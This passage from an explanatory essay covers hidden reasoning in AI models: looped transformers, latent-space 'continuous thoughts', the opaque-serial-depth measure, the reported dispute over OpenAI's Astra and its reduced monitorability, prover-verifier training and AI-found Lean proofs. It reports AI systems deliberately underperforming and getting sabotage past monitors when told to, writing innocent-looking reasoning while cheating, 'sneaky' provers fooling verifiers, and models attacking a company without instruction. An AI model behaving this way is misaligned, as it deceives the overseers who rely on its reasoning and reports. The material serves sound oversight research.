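s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1)), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(s(r))

where *x* is the text so far, *P*, *R* and *C* are the three groups of layers, *e* is the converted text, *s* is the state that the loop keeps updating, and *p* is the set of probabilities. The state has 5,280 numbers for each token.

Each loop begins with the current state, which is a set of random numbers in the first loop. The program joins the state to the converted text, making 10,560 numbers per token, and a learned set of weights reduces these to 5,280. The four middle layers then turn them into the new state, without the model writing a token. The next loop sends the new state through the same four layers with the same weights.

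A familiar way of finding square roots works similarly. To find the square root of 2, you can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replace the guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.417, 1.4142. Each repetition uses the number 2 again, just as each loop uses the converted text again, so the original problem stays available as the answer improves.

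With one loop, the text passes through 8 layers. With 32 loops, it passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. On a test of school mathematics, the model got nothing right with one loop and between 35 and 42 per cent right with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked its answers. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had trained with about 32 loops on average. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that passed text through the middle block only once. After the same amount of training text, this model scored about 2 per cent and the looped model about 10. Both models wrote out their steps in this test, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

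When the program could stop looping once the probabilities settled, the model took about 3.5 more loops per token on moral dilemmas than on high-school mathematics. An observer might therefore be able to tell from the number of loops that a problem was hard for the model, but not what its reasoning was about.

A model designed with a loop does not necessarily use it. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and running 32 loops worked no better than running one.

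The model normally discards its state after each token and starts the next one from random numbers, although attention can still use stored numbers from earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which reduced the number of loops by one or two and needed no retraining. A line of reasoning could then continue in the activations through an entire answer.

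### Replacing written steps with activations

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed written tokens from part of the reasoning. Their method, Coconut, feeds the last row of activations from the model's top layer back in at the bottom as though it were the next word. The model takes a set number of these steps, called continuous thoughts, and then returns to writing.

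As with messages between agents, a row of activations can hold far more information than a word. A row of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17. A model may use much less of the row than that, since many of the numbers may duplicate one another or make no difference to later layers. The 17 bits are also a maximum, reached only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely. In the earlier example, where "money", "past" and "brass" had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, the choice carries only about 1.2 bits. A model can also write many tokens, and about 9,600 of them would have the same maximum capacity as the row.

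The extra room might let a model keep several options open. Hao and colleagues tested this with ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. To solve one, the model has to find a chain of statements linking a name to the right category. In one puzzle, "Alex" belonged to four categories. After one continuous thought, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". A model that had written down "lempus" after the first step would probably have followed the wrong branch.

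Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in several ways and compared the percentage of correct answers:

| Training method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training stages without continuous thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Coconut beat written reasoning easily on ProsQA, but the continuous thoughts contributed only 1.5 points of its score. The rest of the gain came from the training stages, in which the researchers removed written steps one at a time. In mathematics, the continuous thoughts added 12.5 points, but Coconut still did worse than a model that wrote its steps in words.

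Coconut also needed language to learn. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model directly on continuous thoughts, it scored 14.4 per cent in mathematics, no better than a model trained only on answers. The experiment shows that reasoning in activations is possible, but it gives little reason to think a model would easily develop it without written examples.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains that each of Coconut's continuous thoughts takes up a position in the sequence, as a word would, while the extra loops in a recurrent-depth model don't make the sequence longer. A reader could at least count the gaps that Coconut leaves in a transcript, but couldn't tell from a looped model's transcript how many times it had looped.

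### Measuring how much a model can do unread

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes comparing such designs by their opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by breaking the computation into operations on one or two numbers, such as a single addition, and counting the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up. Counting layers would be a cruder measure, because designers disagree about what counts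 as a layer.

One worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by four weights at once, then applies a simple function to each result, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights in one step, adds the results in two steps and applies the function in one more, which adds 4 to the depth. The output multiplies in one step and adds in two, which brings the total depth to 9.

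Suppose a system runs this network three times and feeds each result into the next run. If it writes each result in readable form between runs, its opaque serial depth is 9, because no stretch of computation without readable output is longer than that. If it passes each number directly to the next run, the depth is 27, even though the system does the same work.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapted the measure so that AI companies could report it. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

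depth = L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *D* the count of numbers in each row, *T* the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, rows of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. What happens to that figure over a long piece of reasoning depends on the design:

| How the model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
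|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 5,160 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens and runs the whole stack twice for each | 10,320 |
| Takes 1,000 steps in activations, as in Coconut | 5,160,000 |

Written tokens don't add to the depth because a person can read each one. Scale alone also adds little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, at no more than 11,662, and doubling the length of its text adds only 20. Among open models that reason in words, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. A memory that stored activations between conversations would remove the limit, because a model could keep adding unread computation indefinitely.

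Depth matters because some problems appear to need it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures are true, shallow computations cannot solve certain planning problems, however many operations they perform in parallel. But depth is only an upper limit on how much step-by-step work a model does. In Geiping's failed run, the model had learned to ignore its loops, yet the depth would have been the same as in the successful run.

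The depth also depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research counts any ordinary text from a model that began by learning to predict human writing, even if later training makes the text illegible. Mythos 5's card notation would therefore add nothing to its depth. Redwood chose this rule so that a developer could calculate the depth before training, when nobody can yet know how readable the model's reasoning will be.

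### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Until September 2026 the discussion was mostly about research models. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

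Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped develop its depth measure, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development" for AI safety and security so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was accurate. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, found that several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further.

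OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (quoted in TNW, 2026). *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account, but Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. In Kahn's paraphrase, Pachocki and his colleagues said they had limited their use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would amount to an admission that they used recurrence, but the paraphrase is weaker evidence than a technical description. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture, and Pachocki promised more details later. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*,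 Raschka (2026) was still calling the claims about the architecture rumours on 9 September.

OpenAI confirmed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

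The confirmed decline does not prove that the report about looping is true. Developers can train a model to combine several written steps into one, so it can do more in a single round without extra depth. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor.

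Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the most extreme possibility, a model that takes very many steps in its activations. If GPT-4's depth were 10,000, Astra's would be at most 20,000, whereas a model of GPT-4's depth that took 1,000 such steps would reach 10 million. Doubling is still substantial by the standards of ordinary transformers, and Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of normal growth. Outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into an actual depth because they don't know the depth of closed models such as GPT-4.

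After the release, Greenblatt turned from the architecture to what the model could do. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as writing that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". This is a better reason for concern than the leaked description, because the ability would matter whether it came from loops or from better training. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* similarly says that some people read too much into the report about recurrent depth, but that Astra's improved ability to work without written reasoning is alarming in itself.

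OpenAI's main defence is that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often. But if the flagging system relied on chains of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of the reasoning that would incriminate it.

All these findings concern GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the September documents do not establish whether the newer model has the same design or how much of its reasoning people can read.

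### How much people would lose

Greenblatt, Pachocki and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also criticised the company over Astra, all co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. They had agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting but was an imperfect safeguard. The paper distinguishes tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to. A monitor can rely on the written reasoning only in the first case, since a model that doesn't need to write can leave out anything.

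The distinction between what a model has to write and what it chooses to write helps to answer people who think written reasoning was never a reliable record. There is evidence that models give unfaithful accounts of how they reached their answers, but Korbak and colleagues note that tests of faithfulness typically use simple questions and do not make this distinction. On harder tasks, a model may still leave things out, but it has to write down some of its working. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed their chain of thought to succeed struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

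A model's chain of thought can be the best record available even when it is incomplete. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already concluded that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. A chain of thought that reveals misbehaviour is very useful, even though the sceptics are right that a clean one is weak evidence of good behaviour.

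A more serious challenge comes from people who expect efficiency to make written reasoning obsolete. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain of thought only make it fluent, and cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive while they reasoned. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Hidden reasoning would also be harder for competitors to copy.

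Those figures may overstate the savings. Geiping's model has only 3.5 billion weights, but because it uses many of them repeatedly, training it took nearly as much computing as training a standard model with 32 billion weights. It did much better in mathematics than OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, but only about as well on most general tests. Looping clearly saved memory in this case, but it is much less clear that it saved computing.

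Reasoning in activations can also be slow to train. When a model learns from existing text, the computer can process every position at once because all the words are already available. With Coconut, it has to finish each continuous thought before starting the next, which Hao and colleagues describe as an obstacle to parallel training. The efficiency case for some unread computation, such as a few loops per token, is therefore clearer than the case for abandoning words.

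Even without new designs, written reasoning may become less informative as models do more in each round. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* as saying that the ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning is "progressively diminishing". The essay also says that OpenAI has invested heavily in such monitoring, according to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. The company therefore depends on a method that its chief scientist expects to weaken.

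Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable made their chains of thought more useful to monitors, even where that usefulness had already declined. The paper leaves open how well the gains would last through further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Such training would also have to avoid the problem Baker and colleagues found, in which a model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating.

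### Proposals to disclose or limit unread reasoning

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test how well monitors can use their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. They also suggested that a company deploying a design without monitorable reasoning should document its decision in the system card. OpenAI published unflattering monitoring results for Astra, in line with the first proposal. The second would call for a public account of the architecture only if Astra's reasoning no longer counts as monitorable, and the paper set no threshold for that.

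Redwood Research wants companies to disclose the opaque serial depth of their models. This is a single number, so disclosing it would reveal less to competitors than describing the architecture, and a company could calculate it before training the model. Redwood also suggests that companies disclose when they have trained a model on the outputs of a deeper one, in case the shallower model inherits some of the deeper one's dangers.

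A limit would go further than disclosure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs altogether, and Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. A cap on depth would exclude a model that takes thousands of steps in its activations, but it would be much less effective against gradual change. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra would have met a cap set at twice the depth of GPT-4, even though its reasoning became substantially harder to monitor. A standard would therefore also need to test directly how well a model's reasoning can be monitored.

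Rules also have to anticipate attempts to meet their wording but not their purpose. Redwood Research describes a system that converts its activations into blocks of text after each step and then back again. Training would have shaped the text to store the activations as exactly as possible, so it might mean nothing to a reader. Redwood would count the whole process as unread. Korbak and colleagues worried that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their present form could rule out better safety methods, such as training that corrects a model's reasoning directly.

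## Correct answers that people find hard to follow

People are supposed to be able to follow the text that a model writes for its users, and disclosing how much of its reasoning goes unread would not make that text clearer. In 2026 users began to complain that this text was getting harder to read. People who tried Mythos 5 before its release reported "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" to Anthropic, and said that the model volunteered fewer explanations of what it was doing. Anthropic said that none of this feedback was entirely new for its models. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has the same weights and presumably the same tendencies.

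### Constructions that slow readers down

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for a measurable basis for such complaints. In text from 14 models, they counted constructions that had slowed readers down in earlier experiments. Nine were recent models: four from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models.

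| Construction | Example | Difficulty for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the book the professor wrote | No word signals that a clause is starting |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | The reader must work out which noun modifies which |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Thing as the subject of a verb for living beings | this asymmetry bites | The reader expects a person or an animal |
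| Subject far from its verb | The guitar sitting in the corner … teaches you zero chords | The reader must remember the subject until the verb comes |

They also measured how often a model put together two words that never occur side by side in a large collection of ordinary text.

The material was 120 casual conversations with another model playing the user, 45 programming sessions and 980 essays. For comparison, Clark and colleagues used film subtitles, posts from a question-and-answer site and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school pupils. They also had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model could have said the same thing more plainly.

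All nine recent models used more rare word pairs than the human writers, and more often gave things verbs that are meant for living beings. In conversation, most of them also put related words farther apart, strung more nouns together and left out "that" more often. The translated versions were generally plainer than the originals. Three of the small models were versions of Olmo at different stages of training. The effects were weakest in the one that had only learned to predict text, stronger in the one trained to follow instructions, and strongest in the one trained to reason. This is good evidence that the later training contributes to the problem.

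The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because, for rare word pairs and misplaced subjects, it relies on the essays. An adult newspaper columnist might also use more rare word pairs than a 14-year-old. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but that can't be the whole explanation because the Llama models' text changed little. Clark and colleagues counted constructions but did not test readers, so their study does not show how much comprehension suffers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of Spanish-language legal answers, found that models wrote only modestly denser prose than human experts.

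Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and favours short ones. To test this, they trained a small model to turn descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty λ for every token. In some runs, a second penalty of strength β discouraged the model from departing from its original habits. If two correct versions of a sentence differ by Δ tokens, the model that maximises its reward satisfies

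log[P(short) / P(long)] = log[P₀(short) / P₀(long)] + λΔ/β

where P₀ is the original model's probability for each version and P the trained model's. Suppose the original model used "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong" equally often. The short version saves one token. With β at 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token raises its share to 56 per cent, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92 per cent.

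Without the second penalty, even the smallest penalty for length made the model drop "that" more than 98 per cent of the time, whereas people tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. With no penalties, some runs ended up always dropping "that" and others never dropping it, so chance alone could determine which form the model used.

The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", which the model had not practised. But only one of four unrelated constructions shifted, and only in the runs without the second penalty. The experiment therefore explains missing words much better than it explains phrases like "this asymmetry bites". Clark and colleagues could not watch the large commercial models during training, so their account of those models is still conjecture.

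Developers seem able to reverse the trend. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, with a clear difference in eight. Anthropic also promised less stock phrasing in Fable 5.1. Reviewers at the technology publication Every found its explanations easier to follow, though it still routinely wrote more words than they asked for.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

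Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model for correct answers could make its solutions unreadable by making them longer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only the final answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways, one after another. Late in training its text was largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct. They gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions produced after less training.

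The remedy was to reward a strong model for solutions that a much weaker one could check. The strong model, called the prover, writes a solution. The weak one, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing to train as the prover. The researchers instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and its reward is

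reward = c × h × v

where *c* is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, *h* is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role, and *v* is how far the verifier's score exceeds the average for the prover's attempts at that problem. An attempt that does not beat the average gets −1. A correct helpful solution that beats the average by 0.8 therefore earns 0.8, and so does a wrong sneaky one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on the prover's earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones that succeeded, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

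In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round had the right steps but gave 9 times 5 as 36. In one from the third round, the multiplication was correct but Shawna was five times as old as Aliya, so her father came out at 75. Someone who checks only the arithmetic would miss that mistake.

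Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for the small verifier also became easier for people to judge. By the end of training, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and people judged its helpful solutions as accurately as the original model's. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as when the researchers rewarded correctness alone, a loss they called a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the share of problems solved at 60 per cent, against 80 per cent when only correctness was rewarded.

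Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. In their tests with small models, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the original method. They suggest that the original method may have done badly partly because its model could not reason privately before writing a solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

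A translator makes an answer easier to check, but its text doesn't necessarily describe how the solver found that answer. It would therefore be a poor substitute for monitoring the solver's reasoning. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, and the experiments covered only school mathematics. In Kirchner and colleagues' tests, training worked badly when the verifier was far too weak or as large as the prover. It is uncertain whether people would be suitable verifiers for a model far more capable than they are.

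### What a proof checker guarantees

In advanced mathematics, a program can check an argument without judging whether it is convincing. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. It checks the last line of a long proof as strictly as the first.

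The proof checker Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13, but writes that beyond any number there are primes *p* and *q* that differ by at most 2. This is easy to prove, because *p* and *q* can be the same prime. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be unproven.

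The largest test of this kind of checking came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

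One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

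*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through all of it in less than half an hour. People now have better grounds for believing this theorem than for believing many results that a few referees have read. But none of these checks required anyone to understand the idea behind the proof.

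Kirchner and colleagues found that text a small language model could check was also easier for people to check, probably because both were given ordinary prose. Lean verifies proofs far more reliably than any small model, but a proof that passes can still be unreadable.

### Three theorems and three kinds of ignorance

How much people gain from a machine-checked proof depends on what they understood beforehand. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s and specialists had studied his argument ever since, so the new version made them more certain of something they already understood.

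The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. Its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors, so hardly anyone knows all of it. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a checked version in 24 days. The agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Well before AI wrote any proofs, then, mathematicians relied on one that was too long for a single person to master, and the agents' work made it more trustworthy.

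Mathematicians were certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. He first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years. Alpöge also said he expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

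So far, mathematicians have mainly learned that the hypothesis is true. That is useful in itself, because many other results depend on it or on a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if the generalised hypothesis held. Alpöge announced proofs of both hypotheses, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Miller's guarantee therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and people can rely on it without understanding Alpöge's proof.

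Mathematicians clearly want more than this. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, reports that a talk by Thorne, a number theorist, packed the lecture theatre at Cambridge. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. A readable proof may also come from elsewhere. Landymore mentions a mathematician who says he worked on the problem for more than a decade and has released his own proof of under 1,000 pages.

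### Whether understanding is the goal

On 11 September 2026, two months before Alpöge's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned against treating famous problems as a contest. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by using the problems as a benchmark.

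The proxy used to work well because a person who settled a famous conjecture usually had to develop new ideas and explain them to sceptical colleagues, who could then use them elsewhere. A company that wants to show what its model can do has less reason to explain a proof once a checker has accepted it. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao called for more credit for "proof digestion", the work of explaining, refereeing and improving a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

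De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so Alpöge's code does not qualify. But they observe that human proofs are often incomplete, depend on unstated assumptions and contain small mistakes. If insight is essential to a proof, a flawed human argument may count as one while a flawless formal argument does not. Their definition describes what mathematicians value, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

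A result from October 2026 suggests that people can come to understand an AI's proof quickly. The result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which *n* variables can each be true or false and must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. At that rate, doubling the number of variables squares the time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

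In that case, the machine's proof had already shown that the hypothesis was false, so people could look for a better argument against it without fear of wasting years on something impossible. The Fields medallists could fairly reply that these researchers were digesting a proof, which is the work they want mathematicians to value. The two sides disagree less about whether understanding matters than about whether enough people will do this work when machines produce proofs faster than anyone can read them.

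Lean can help people shorten a proof, because they can delete part of it or substitute a shorter argument and the checker will show at once whether the theorem still follows. If Alpöge is right that most of his proof is unnecessary, machines could do much of this cutting before people begin to read. But a shorter proof need not contain an idea that anyone can grasp, and the speed of the 3-SAT simplifications may not be typical. Mathematicians have spent decades writing a shorter proof of the classification of finite simple groups, even though they started from arguments that people had written.

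## Whether machines use concepts that people can learn

A machine's proof might stay unreadable however much people shorten it, because it relies on an idea that no person has. Defining its terms would not be enough, since no familiar idea would match them. By contrast, when o3 wrote "watchers" for human overseers, it used an odd word for a familiar idea, and a reader only needed to learn what the word meant.

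Even then, people may be able to learn the idea. They can build some new concepts out of old ones. Chess players use the German word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if he could pass, but has to move and so makes things worse. Someone who has never thought of this can understand it from one sentence. Other concepts are hard to define, but people can learn them from examples, as they learn to recognise a composer's style. People would be unable to learn an idea only if neither way worked.

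### Move 37 and the search for new chess concepts

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong. People still cite the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

A program can make a surprising chess move without using a new concept. It may have calculated more than a person could, or used a familiar idea in an unusual place. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities from knowledge that people lack altogether. But it also counts new uses of old ideas as "superhuman knowledge", so its claim to have found such knowledge is more modest than it sounds.

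The researchers studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A direction *v* is a list of multipliers, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its multiplier and adding up the results gives a score, written *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations *z*. To find directions without knowing what they would mean, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with ones it had considered and rejected. If a concept motivated the plan, its score should be higher throughout the chosen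 continuation:

v · z(chosen, t) > v · z(rejected, t) for every step t

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Over two steps, the chosen continuation gives (2, 1, 5) and then (4, 2, 3), and the rejected one gives (1, 3, 5) and then (2, 1, 4). Only the first number is higher for the chosen continuation at both steps, so the direction (1, 0, 0) meets the condition, with scores of 2 and 4 for the chosen continuation and 1 and 2 for the rejected one. One of the real layers had 16,384 numbers, so many directions could fit a single comparison. The researchers therefore compared several rejected continuations and preferred directions with few nonzero multipliers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the condition.

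### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the directions stood for known ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. It learned faster from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

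The second stage tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from each set, using the same number of directions, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

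This tests what appears in human games, which may differ from what human players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock.

### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers turned each concept into puzzles by collecting positions to which its direction applied, and they counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

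| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had made no difference, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, was statistically significant, though they consider the experiment only a proof of concept.

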